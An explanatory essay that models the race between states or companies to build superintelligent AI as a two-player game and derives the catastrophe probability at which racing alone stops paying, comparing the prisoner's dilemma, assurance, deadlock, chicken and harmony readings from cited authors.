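# How likely must catastrophe be before racing to build advanced AI stops paying? Cutoff probabilities in two-player race games

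## The AI race as a two-player game, and the types of game it could be

The AI race is the competition among states and companies to be first to build superintelligent AI, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. The winner might gain a decisive economic and military advantage, but it might also lose control of the AI, which would endanger both sides equally. Each side must therefore choose between racing and holding back, and the better choice depends partly on what the other side does.

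Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, can model the AI race as a game between two players, such as the United States and China or two companies. Each player chooses whether to race or hold back, based partly on its estimate of the catastrophe probability, the chance that a racer's AI escapes control and ruins both sides. A player has good reason to race if it thinks this probability is negligible, and no reason to if it thinks catastrophe is certain. Between those extremes, the game changes from one well-known type to another, and the prospects for restraint change with it.

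### Reading a payoff matrix

A payoff matrix lists what each player gets from every combination of choices, so it has four cells when two players have two choices each. Each number is how much a player values the outcome, with zero for a world in which both hold back. Suppose that winning safely is worth +1, losing to a rival who keeps control of its AI is worth −1, and catastrophe is worth −9. Suppose also that the first superintelligent AI determines the outcome, that two racers are equally likely to build it, and that the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent whether one side races or both do.

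If only A races, A has a 95 percent chance of +1 and a 5 percent chance of −9, for an expected payoff of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. B has a 95 percent chance of −1 and the same 5 percent chance of −9, for an expected payoff of −1.4. If both race, each is equally likely to win, so the expected gains and losses from winning or losing cancel, leaving each with −0.45 from the risk of catastrophe. A's payoff comes first in each cell below.

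| Catastrophe probability 5% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −1.4, 0.5 |
| **A races** | 0.5, −1.4 | −0.45, −0.45 |

Each column of the matrix fixes B's choice, so A's best choice can be found by comparing A's payoffs down the column. If B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back and 0.5 by racing. If B races, A gets −1.4 by holding back and −0.45 by racing. Racing is therefore A's dominant choice, meaning it is better for A whatever B does. The matrix is symmetrical, so racing is also dominant for B.

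A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. The only one in this matrix is the bottom right cell, where both race and each gets −0.45. Both would prefer the top left cell, where each gets 0, but there each would gain by switching if the other did not. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. Each suspect gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, so both inform and both serve longer than if both had kept quiet.

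Now raise the catastrophe probability to 20 percent and leave everything else as it was.

| Catastrophe probability 20% | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2.6, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −2.6 | −1.8, −1.8 |

If B holds back, A now prefers to hold back too, since 0 is better than −1. If B races, A still prefers to race, since −1.8 is better than −2.6. In that case the danger exists whatever A does, and racing at least gives A a chance of winning. Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. In the stag hunt story, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, so a hunter who suspects that the others will leave to chase rabbits does better to chase one too.

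### Five types of game

The type of game depends only on how each player ranks the four outcomes. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) gives the rankings for the prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken in relations between states, where no higher authority enforces promises. It also describes harmony and deadlock as the cases in which the problem of cooperation disappears. The five games are set out below, with racing and holding back as the two choices.

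| Game | A player's ranking, best to worst | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | race alone > both hold back > both race > hold back alone | both race |
| Assurance game | both hold back > race alone > both race > hold back alone | both hold back, or both race |
| Deadlock | race alone > both race > both hold back > hold back alone | both race |
| Chicken | race alone > both hold back > hold back alone > both race | one races and the other holds back |
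| Harmony | both hold back > race alone > hold back alone > both race | both hold back |

In game theory, a race is a deadlock if racing is the dominant strategy for each player and both prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. The term does not mean a standstill, as it does in ordinary English. Oye's example is a United States and a Soviet Union that both prefer arms racing to arms control. An AI example comes from *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). In each round of that game, a player who develops unsafely against a safe rival gets 2.4, two unsafe players get 2 each, two safe players get 1 each, and a safe player facing an unsafe one gets 0.6. Each round taken alone is therefore a deadlock. Only the risk of disaster that builds up over the whole race can make mutual safety better for both players.

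Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. As W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* points out, players rank the outcomes as they do in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the last two are swapped. The swap leaves neither player with a dominant choice, because each wants to do the opposite of what the other does. An AI race would be a game of chicken if both sides racing made catastrophe so likely that each would rather lose to the other than race too.

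In a harmony game, holding back is the dominant strategy for both players. This is true whether a player's second-best outcome is holding back alone or racing alone. Oye defines harmony more narrowly, requiring that a player prefer holding back alone to racing alone.

The five types are closely related. Swapping the two middle outcomes in the players' ranking turns deadlock into a prisoner's dilemma. Swapping the top two then gives an assurance game, and swapping the bottom two of that gives harmony. Bruns (2018) describes the same path from prisoner's dilemma through stag hunt to a game without conflict, to show how rules and institutions might repair a bad situation. In the AI race, a change in what the players believe about catastrophe can reorder the outcomes without any institution's help. In the two matrices above, racing alone dropped below mutual restraint somewhere between a 5 and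 a 20 percent probability of catastrophe.

Mutual racing is an equilibrium in three of the five games, so we can't tell which game two rivals are in just by seeing them race. They may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in an assurance game where they fear each other, or in deadlock, where both want to race. Oye repeats a warning from another political scientist, Harrison Wagner, that analysts who see conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest, because there may not have been one.

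### What an agreement would need

The type of game determines what could make an agreement not to race effective. Suppose that A and B sign one when the probability of catastrophe is 5 percent, and that A is certain B will comply. A still gains 0.5 by racing in secret, and B has the same incentive if it is certain of A, so trust does not help. The agreement needs a penalty larger than 0.5 to enforce it against whichever side breaks it.

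At 20 percent, A would lose a full point by racing while B complies. The threat to the agreement is now A's fear that B will race anyway, which would leave A at −2.6 if it held back, compared with −1.8 if it raced too. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a treaty in an assurance game does not strictly need enforcement once both sides are sure of each other, and that the hard part is verification and assurance. As the post acknowledges, this claim is about incentives and sets aside the politics and personalities that could still cause a deal to fail.

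*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) distinguishes verification from enforcement in the same way. Verification gives each side information about the other, while enforcement changes the payoffs of the side that defects. Enforcement can therefore turn one game into another. In the 5 percent matrix, for example, a penalty of 0.6 for racing against a complying partner lowers the payoff of racing alone from 0.5 to −0.1, which is below the payoff of mutual restraint. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, where the remaining task is to convince each side that the other will comply.

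In deadlock, neither side wants an agreement to hold back, so there is nothing to enforce or verify unless both first come to rank the outcomes differently. In harmony, both sides hold back without an agreement. In chicken, each side prefers mutual restraint to both racing but would most like to race alone, so an agreement has to remove that temptation.

Repetition is another remedy for prisoner's dilemmas, because players who expect to meet again can reward restraint and punish cheating. Oye makes this "shadow of the future" one of his three explanations of why states cooperate. It helps least where the race ends with one side permanently ahead, since the loser then has no later round in which to retaliate.

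### The dispute over which game the AI race is

The worry that competition makes developers careless predates the current rivalry between the United States and China. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) treats it as a collective action problem among companies, in which a race to the bottom can leave safety below the level the companies themselves would prefer. This is the pattern of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player's best reply leads to an outcome that is worse for all of them than cooperation.

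The best-known version about states comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. *The Free World Must Prevail* (Aschenbrenner 2024) argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence, or perhaps only months, would give one side complete military dominance, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because "breakout" would be too easy. He compares such a treaty with nuclear arms control in the 1980s, when the superpowers could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have gained little. An agreement to have no nuclear weapons at all would be much less stable, since the first side to cheat would overpower everyone else, and he thinks an agreement on superintelligence would have the same problem.

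Aschenbrenner never uses the words "prisoner's dilemma". He cites both the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on it, which the matrices treat as separate motives. If the incentive is real, the game is a prisoner's dilemma (or deadlock), and he is right that a bare promise cannot hold. If only the fear is real, it is an assurance game, and a treaty could hold. He thinks a neck-and-neck race would be extremely dangerous, and he wants the United States far enough ahead to use some of its lead to work on safety. In effect, he believes that a lone racer faces a lower probability of catastrophe than two close rivals do, which would make racing alone more attractive than it is in the 20 percent matrix.

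The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to refute this outlook, and they begin by representing it as a payoff matrix. As they reconstruct it, the view assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI at least as proficient as the best humans in every cognitive field) will soon be feasible, that sole control of it brings world dominance, that national security depends on who has that control, and that a rival is racing or soon will be.

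| The racing view, as reconstructed | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The paper then revises the payoffs in three steps. It lowers the payoff of mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race carries many dangers, and the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not dominate. It then raises the payoff of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. These changes turn the game into a stag hunt. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter, not their size. That is fair, but it means the paper's conclusions don't follow from the matrices, which only illustrate them.

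Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's first step, making a two-sided race worse, doesn't change the type of game. Racing remains dominant as long as holding back alone is worse still. The game also stops being a prisoner's dilemma if mutual restraint becomes better than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone only because they doubt how much the winner would gain, but a lone racer's AI can also escape control, which is a reason to lower that payoff further.

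In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts compares three games in which building costs 1, each player has 10 to lose, and everyone gets 0 if nobody builds. In the ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone takes the other's 10. In the "suicide race", everything is destroyed if either side builds. In the "safety-or-suicide race", the chance of destruction is 50 percent, and the arms race payoffs apply if it doesn't happen.

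| Grace's game | Build alone | Hold back alone | Both build | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 9 | −10 | −1 | prisoner's dilemma |
| Suicide race | −11 | −10 | −11 | harmony |
| Safety-or-suicide race | −1 | −10 | −6 | assurance game |

The payoffs in the last row are halfway between those in the other two, and a player in that game wants to do whatever the other does. Grace says that she made up the parameters and that extinction is not really ten times as bad as the cost of the research. She claims only that even simple models do not make it obvious that the AI race is an arms race. They also do not make it obvious that a player should hold back against a rival who is certain to build, since −6 is still better than −10.

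In a 2023 article for TIME, Grace wrote that someone can always win a classic arms race, at least in theory, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, distinguishes what people are doing from what is in their interest. Many groups are clearly building AI as fast as they can. She compares them to cities hauling wooden horses through their gates. Each city is anxious to get its horse inside before its enemies do, but nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and the fact that other cities are hauling theirs in is no evidence either way.

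Others have since adopted the assurance reading. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits Katzke and Futerman, and separately Young, with arguing that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The older label is still in use. Abraham, Kavner and Moon put it in the title of their report for the research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, though their model allows both readings. The White House also uses the language of racing, and called its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", as Arbel and Tokson (2026) recount in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*.

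## The probability at which racing alone stops paying

The matrices for 5 and 20 percent are cases of a general matrix in which the probability of catastrophe can take any value. Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, set out this general matrix in the summer of 2026 in the LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*. The matrix is one of the simplest models that give an exact figure for how likely catastrophe must be before a side no longer wants to race against a rival who holds back.

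### The general matrix

In the matrix, W is the value of winning safely, L is the harm from losing to a rival whose AI stays under control, D is the harm from catastrophe, and q is the probability the players assign to catastrophe. L and D are positive, and the formulas subtract them. Mutual restraint has a value of 0 because nothing happens if nobody builds, so W, L and D measure how much better or worse an outcome is than a world without the race.

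Suppose A races and B holds back. With probability 1 − q, A keeps control of its AI, so A gets W and B loses L. With probability q, A loses control and both sides suffer D. A's expected payoff is therefore (1 − q)W − qD, and B's is −(1 − q)L − qD.

If both race, each has an even chance of being first. If the winner keeps control, a player gets W half the time and −L the other half, which averages (W − L)/2. Each player's expected payoff is therefore (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are symmetric.

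| A's payoff | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0 | −(1 − q)L − qD |
| **A races** | (1 − q)W − qD | (1 − q)(W − L)/2 − qD |

Papenhausen also sets L equal to W, reasoning that the winner will use its AI to take something from the loser, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In the running example, W and L are likewise both 1, and D is 9.

Several assumptions keep the matrix this small. The most important is that the first superintelligent AI determines the outcome, because it can defeat any later AI or stop it from becoming superintelligent. Only the winner's AI can then cause the catastrophe, however badly the loser's is built. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes a similar assumption in a more complicated model, where the chance of avoiding catastrophe depends on the winner's strategy.

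The matrix also uses the same q whether one player races or both do, so a second racer adds no danger. That assumption is favorable to racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue from the opposite premise, that racers give up some safety for speed. Finally, both players hold the same q, they choose only once, and the matrix deducts nothing from their payoffs for racing itself.

### Deriving the cutoff

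If A is sure that B will hold back, it only has to compare (1 − q)W − qD with 0. Racing pays as long as (1 − q)W is larger than qD. Moving the terms that contain q to one side turns this into W > q(W + D), so racing alone stops paying once q reaches

q = W / (W + D).

This probability is the first cutoff, and it works like the break-even point of a bet. Someone who stands to win 1 or lose 9 has to win nine times out of ten to break even, so the bet is a bad one if the chance of losing is above 10 percent.

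| Cost of catastrophe, compared with the value of winning | First cutoff |
|---|---|
| equal | 50% |
| 4 times as large | 20% |
| 9 times as large | 10% |
| 99 times as large | 1% |

The cutoff depends only on the ratio of D to W, so doubling every payoff does not change it, and the two players' gains need no common unit. But the ratio requires more than a ranking of outcomes, which is all that the matrices of Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are meant to give. A lone racer's payoff is an average of a very good outcome and a very bad one, so it depends on how good and how bad they are. A ranking therefore cannot show how probable catastrophe must be to turn one type of game into another.

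In the running example, the formulas reduce to 1 − 10q for racing alone, −9q for mutual racing and −1 − 8q for holding back alone.

| q | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.4 | prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −1.8 | the first cutoff |
| 20% | −1 | 0 | −1.8 | −2.6 | assurance game |
| 50% | −4 | 0 | −4.5 | −5 | assurance game |
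| 90% | −8 | 0 | −8.1 | −8.2 | assurance game |

Racing alone draws level with mutual restraint at exactly 10 percent and falls below it after that. Nothing else in the ranking changes. (If winning were worth more than losing costs, there would also be a deadlock at very low probabilities.)

Each extra percentage point of q lowers the payoff of racing alone by 0.1, which lowers the penalty needed to enforce an agreement by the same amount. The penalty has to exceed 0.5 when q is 5 percent, but only 0.1 when q is 9 percent. So as players come to see catastrophe as more likely, an agreement becomes easier to enforce even while they are still tempted to cheat.

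The formula also fits Katja Grace's "safety-or-suicide race", in which a lone builder gains 9 if all goes well and loses 11 if it does not. The cutoff is 9/20, or 45 percent. Grace put the chance of destruction at 50 percent, just above the cutoff, so her game is an assurance game. At 40 percent it would be a prisoner's dilemma.

Papenhausen cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. Some of those working on it feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They calculated the probability before the first test and found it was small. Papenhausen argues that if it had been large enough, an agreement not to build the bomb would have been a stag hunt, whatever the bomb's military value.

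*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reaches a similar result with a separate model, in which two players can each press a button that starts recursive self-improvement, the process in which an AI makes itself more capable. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the paper's risk parameter is 3/4 and the risks add up if both players press. When the parameter is 3/2 and the risks do not add up, the game is a stag hunt, in which neither choice is dominant. The general matrix also assumes that risks do not add up, since its q stays the same when a second racer joins.

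Above the first cutoff, a side that cares only about itself has a reason to hold back if its rival does. Grace had already argued that going fast is not clearly good "even selfishly". *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a moratorium can be in a state's own interest under certain conditions, and treats whether those conditions now hold as a separate question.

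Papenhausen's title is also stronger than the model supports. In the model, the AI race *is* a prisoner's dilemma if q is low enough, and a footnote to the post's conclusion exempts readers whose own estimates put them below the cutoff. The claim that the real race is above the cutoff depends on two further judgements. The first is that catastrophe is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, which Papenhausen calls "a pretty conservative assumption". The second is that decision-makers take the risk seriously enough, and the evidence for this is mainly public statements by the heads of AI companies.

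### Why the cost of losing drops out

L does not appear in the formula for the first cutoff, even though the fear of losing is probably the most common reason people give for racing. This cutoff applies to a player whose rival is holding back, so the player cannot lose the race. The player wins if its AI stays under control, and both sides are ruined if the AI escapes.

Suppose the payoff from losing is −100 instead of −1, because the winner would enslave the loser, and q is still 20 percent. Racing alone still gives −1, but mutual racing now gives each side −41.4, and holding back alone gives −81.8. The order of the four outcomes is unchanged, so the game is still an assurance game.

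A large L makes it worse to be wrong about the rival. A side that holds back while its rival races is now 40.4 points worse off than if it had raced, compared with 0.8 in the running example. A player with that much to lose will want much stronger evidence that the other side is complying, and may well race without it. Papenhausen claims only that losing, however bad, never turns an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, which is correct within the model.

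The first cutoff also doesn't depend on the odds of winning a two-sided race, because those odds affect a player's payoff only when both players race.

### Whether restraint needs a probability "well north of 50%"

Papenhausen wrote partly in answer to Hunter Ash, who argued on social media in 2026 that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. Ash wrote that a state can build nuclear weapons and keep them in case of attack. With superintelligent AI, "Making it and 'firing' it are the same action", so a side that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. If its rival builds the AI in secret and keeps control of it, Ash argued, the side that held back has lost for good. He concluded that "the deterrence math doesn't work" unless a player's probability of doom is "well north of 50%".

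In the general matrix, the first cutoff is 50 percent when catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and it is higher only when catastrophe is less bad than winning is good. For a cutoff of 75 percent, a player would have to think winning is three times as good as catastrophe is bad. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the cutoff is 10 percent. Ash does not say how he compares the two outcomes. His figure may come from the intuition that a gamble is worth taking if it will probably succeed, which is true only when the possible gain and loss are about the same size.

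A few people might knowingly accept his figure. A commenter on Papenhausen's post suggested that winning could be at least as good as catastrophe is bad, since catastrophe "just kills everyone" while the winner could use the resources of the reachable universe for whatever it values. But the commenter doubted that real decision-makers think this way. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows for the more common view that losing control would be worse than winning would be good.

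Ash might also be making a different point, since his main worry is a rival who builds in secret. That worry concerns the other column of the matrix, where B races, and 50 percent is not the right figure there either. In the running example, a player who knows that its rival is racing does better to race too, even at 90 percent, where it gets −8.1 from racing and −8.2 from holding back. So if Ash is certain that the other side will cheat, he should say that no probability short of certainty justifies restraint. If he is unsure, the answer depends on both q and how likely cheating is.

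That makes secrecy the stronger part of his argument. He also thinks compliance with a treaty would be nearly impossible to enforce. If he is right that neither side could tell what the other was doing, two rivals could race even when the chance of catastrophe was 20 or 50 percent. But they would be racing out of mistrust, so better inspections could change their minds.

Papenhausen also disputes the contrast with nuclear weapons. Building them can be a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding whether to use them is a different game when both sides can retaliate. In the post's example, each side gets 0 if neither strikes. A side that strikes alone suffers retaliation and gets −2, while its victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4 rather than −5, because its own strike may destroy some of the weapons aimed at it. This is an assurance game, and its outcomes rank in the same order as those of the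 AI race at 20 percent.

Racing alone resembles a nuclear first strike only above the first cutoff. A state that strikes first suffers because its victim retaliates, whereas a lone racer suffers only if its own AI escapes. When q is low, that risk is too small to outweigh the prize. Ash is right that a side that held back could not punish the winner, but restraint above the cutoff does not depend on punishment, because the risk of escape already outweighs the prize.

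### The case for a permanent prisoner's dilemma

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) gives a more developed argument for the traditional reading. It argues that overfishing begins as a prisoner's dilemma, since each fleet gains by taking more than its share. As stocks collapse, fleets gain less from cheating, and those that meet year after year can punish cheaters, so the game eventually becomes a stag hunt. The essay describes climate change in the same way.

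The essay argues that none of this happens with AGI. A lead in AI does not wear out with use and may well compound. The race may have only one round, after which the winner's position is permanent. A rival's progress or failures of control are also largely invisible from outside, unlike an empty fishery. The essay therefore ranks racing alone highest, at 4, and mutual restraint next, at 3, and concludes that the prisoner's dilemma is permanent.

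These are good reasons to think that the payoffs will not improve by themselves. They do not show that racing alone has the highest payoff to begin with, and the essay itself calls this an "escape hatch". Only a racer who keeps control gets the prize, so if racers are likely to lose control, the payoff of racing alone is "closer to (1) than (4)" and the game becomes more like a stag hunt.

In the general matrix, the payoff from racing alone only has to fall from first place to second, below the payoff from mutual restraint, which happens at 10 percent in the running example. It can't fall to last place while q is below 100 percent, because the side that holds back alone faces the same risk of catastrophe and has no chance of winning. The essay is right, however, about what would have to change. Fishing fleets find out that the fish are gone, but a belief about the probability of catastrophe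 has to come from evidence and persuasion beforehand.

### Racing against a racer

Above the first cutoff, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival who holds back. The best reply to a rival who races does not change. Subtracting A's payoff for holding back from its payoff for racing, when B races, gives

(1 − q)(W + L)/2.

D drops out of the comparison because A faces the same risk of catastrophe whether or not it races. If the winner keeps control, racing gives A an even chance of winning instead of a certain loss. In the running example, this gain is worth 1 − q, or 0.95 at a catastrophe probability of 5 percent, 0.8 at 20 percent and 0.1 at 90 percent. The gain shrinks as q rises but reaches zero only at 100 percent, where racing by either side makes catastrophe certain for both. Papenhausen treats that endpoint as a harmony game and as irrelevant in practice, since nobody can be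 certain of catastrophe.

A weaker competitor has the same incentive. If A had only a 10 percent chance of beating B, racing would still be slightly better for A than conceding, because racing itself subtracts nothing from a player's payoff in this model. In Grace's game, by contrast, building subtracts 1 from each builder's payoff, and racing stops being the best reply to a racing opponent when the probability of catastrophe reaches 90 percent. That cutoff could be much lower if a second racer added to the danger.

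In the base model, mutual racing is an equilibrium at every probability of catastrophe below 100 percent. Above the first cutoff, mutual restraint is an equilibrium too. If two rivals are racing while they believe the probability is 5 percent, and they then come to believe it is 30 percent, each would do better if both stopped, but neither would do better by stopping alone.

Both players must also believe the probability of catastrophe is above the cutoff before either will hold back. Suppose A believes it is 5 percent and B believes it is 20 percent. Racing is dominant for A, so A races whatever B does. B would hold back if A did, but it can see that A will race. By its own estimate, B then gets −1.8 by racing and −2.6 by holding back, so it races too.

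## How the values of winning, losing and holding back move the cutoffs

The running example assumes that mutual restraint is worth 0 and that losing is exactly as bad as winning is good, but either assumption could be wrong. If both sides hold back, the world might benefit from the AI it already has, or it might miss cures that only superintelligence could find. A rival's victory might mean subjugation, or it might benefit everyone. Some changes to these values move the first cutoff, while others leave it unchanged but create a range of low probabilities at which both sides would rather race than hold back.

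### The value of mutual restraint

Let 0 now stand for a world that carries on as it is today, and let V be the value of mutual restraint compared with that. Racing against a rival who holds back pays as long as (1 − q)W − qD is more than V, which puts the first cutoff at

q = (W − V) / (W + D).

In the running example, the cutoff falls from 10 percent to 7 percent if V is 0.3 and rises to 12 percent if V is −0.2.

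Existing AI could make V positive, since it might go on producing medicines and other benefits even if nobody builds superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) imagines that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90 percent within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer superintelligence with less risk of death than waiting ten years carries today. But such benefits count in full only if a race would forfeit them, and the winner would have existing AI too. If existing AI adds 0.3 to the payoffs of both winning and mutual restraint, the cutoff hardly changes, at 1/10.3, or 9.7 percent.

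V could also be positive because restraint lets someone build superintelligence later and more safely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next replaces it. They also give the opposing argument, that safety research advances mainly by studying the newest systems, so slowing AI development also slows safety research.

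In the baseline model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the probability of global catastrophe is 80 percent if the rivals race, 6.7 percent if both observe a two-year pause, and 2.3 percent if both observe a three-year pause. The probabilities with a pause are roughly four times as high if reaching superintelligence at full speed takes three years instead of 18 months.

The value of such a pause depends on what follows it. Suppose the two sides then build superintelligence together, and each gets as much from it as a lone winner would have. With a remaining risk of 6.7 percent, V is 0.33 and the first cutoff is also 6.7 percent. They match because racing now and building later could lead to the same prize or the same disaster, so a side prefers whichever is safer. If each side gets only half the prize, V is −0.14 after the two-year pause and 0.28 after the three-year one. If the pause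 only postpones the race, the chances of winning and losing cancel out, V is −0.6, and the first cutoff rises to 16 percent. A pause that ends in another race is therefore worth less than never building superintelligence, but far more than racing at an 80 percent risk of catastrophe.

V is negative if holding back leaves people exposed to dangers that superintelligence would have removed. Bostrom mainly argues that "the baseline is not safe" because about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from causes that a superintelligence might learn to treat. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that is fatal if untreated.

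Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, considers threats to humanity as a whole, such as nuclear war and engineered diseases, that a safe superintelligence could help prevent. Suppose these threats carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, and safety work reduces the danger of launching superintelligence by 10 percent a year. In this model, it is best to wait until the danger from launching has fallen to about 1 percent. If the background threats are ten times as large, it is best to wait only until that danger has fallen to about 9 percent.

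Bostrom also lists ways a pause could do harm. Enforcing it might require a dangerously powerful state, and hardware might keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden leap in AI when it ends. Those harms lower V. He also lists covert programs run by countries that have signed the agreement, but these belong in a different cell of the matrix, where one side holds back and the other races.

### When both sides would rather race

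In the running example, neither side ever prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, because the chances of winning and losing cancel out. The race becomes attractive to both only if winning is worth more than losing costs. With V at 0, each side prefers mutual racing when (1 − q)(W − L)/2 is larger than qD, which is true when q is below

q = (W − L) / (W − L + 2D).

Below the deadlock cutoff, both sides prefer mutual racing to an agreement to stop. If losing costs 0.5 instead of 1, this cutoff is 0.5/18.5, or 2.7 percent. At a catastrophe probability of 2 percent, mutual racing is worth 0.065 to each side, so both would turn down an agreement. At 5 percent it is worth −0.21, and both would want an agreement but would be tempted to cheat on it. The game is a deadlock below 2.7 percent, a prisoner's dilemma from there to 10 percent, and an assurance game above 10 percent. If losing costs at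 least as much as winning gains (L ≥ W), there is no deadlock.

In a footnote to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Papenhausen mentions the deadlock range but says that "nothing much interesting happens" when L and W differ. That is fair for the first cutoff. But the difference matters a great deal to a negotiator, because neither side in a deadlock wants an agreement.

When the value of restraint, V, is not 0, the numerator of the formula becomes W − L − 2V. A V of −0.2 creates a deadlock below 2.2 percent even in the running example, where W and L are equal. If L is 0.5, a V of 0.25 or more removes the deadlock.

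Raising W, the value of winning, moves both cutoffs up. If winning is worth 2 and losing is still worth −1, the deadlock cutoff is 5.3 percent and the first cutoff is 18 percent.

The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* has a much higher deadlock cutoff. If no disaster occurs, two safe players earn 59 over the whole race for every 68 that two unsafe players earn. Mutual safety becomes the better outcome once the maximum risk of disaster exceeds 9/68, or about 13 percent. The cutoff is higher because a player loses only its earnings in a disaster, whereas in the running example catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good.

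### When the loser shares the gains

The player that loses the race may still gain from it, because the winner might share its medicines and wealth, or these might spread without the winner's help. In the formulas, a gain for the loser is a negative L.

If the loser receives +0.5, the deadlock cutoff is 1.5/19.5, or 7.7 percent, and the prisoner's dilemma covers only the range from there to 10 percent. If the probability of catastrophe is below 5.3 percent, each side would even rather have its rival build superintelligence alone than have nobody build it. If the loser receives as much as the winner, the deadlock cutoff reaches 10 percent and the prisoner's dilemma disappears. Neither side then cares who builds the AI, and both want it built only if the probability of catastrophe is below 10 percent.

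A promise to share therefore has different effects on the two sides of the first cutoff. At a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, each side might race out of fear that the other will. Giving the loser a share of 0.5 reduces the advantage of racing against a racer from 0.8 to 0.2, which should make it easier for each side to trust the other to hold back. At 5 percent, the same promise turns a prisoner's dilemma into a deadlock, in which neither side wants an agreement to hold back.

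*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier to sustain. The apparent conflict with the second result comes from different definitions of a pause. In that paper, a state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, but more slowly and with maximum safety. If the loser also benefits, a pausing state has less to fear from a rival that cuts corners. In the base matrix, nobody builds superintelligence if both hold back, so there are no benefits to share unless someone races.

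### When one side is likely to win

Now suppose that losing is worth −1 again but one side has an 80 percent chance of winning if both race. If the AI stays under control, that side's expected payoff is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so it prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint when q is below 0.6/9.6, or 6.25 percent. Its rival's expected payoff is −0.6 even without a catastrophe, so the rival never prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint.

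At a catastrophe probability of 5 percent, mutual racing is worth 0.12 to the stronger side and −1.02 to the weaker one, so only the weaker side wants an agreement. It has good reason to offer a concession, and one worth more than 0.12 to the stronger side could persuade that side to agree. They would still have to enforce the agreement, because each could gain by racing while the other complied.

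Each side's choice depends on its own estimate of its chance of winning. If both think they have an 80 percent chance, both prefer to race when the probability of catastrophe is below 6.25 percent, although at least one of them must be wrong about its chances. Both sides could be this optimistic at present, since Bostrom describes it as unclear who is ahead and puts any lead at a few months.

### Whose values count

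The results so far take the values of W, L and D as given, but a government, a company and a person with a year to live would each assign different ones. The widest disagreement is over how good winning would be.

Bostrom counts the years of life that people now alive can expect. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which would raise life expectancy to around 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence at once therefore increases average life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 percent.

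This is the first cutoff measured in years of life. Success adds 1,360 years and failure loses 40, so the cutoff is 1,360/1,400, or about 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would be 20/60, or 33 percent. Bostrom's calculation doesn't include a rival. If the medicine reached everyone, it would not matter who won, at least in life-years alone. The AI race would then be like the case in which the loser gains as much as the winner, and there would be no prisoner's dilemma at any probability.

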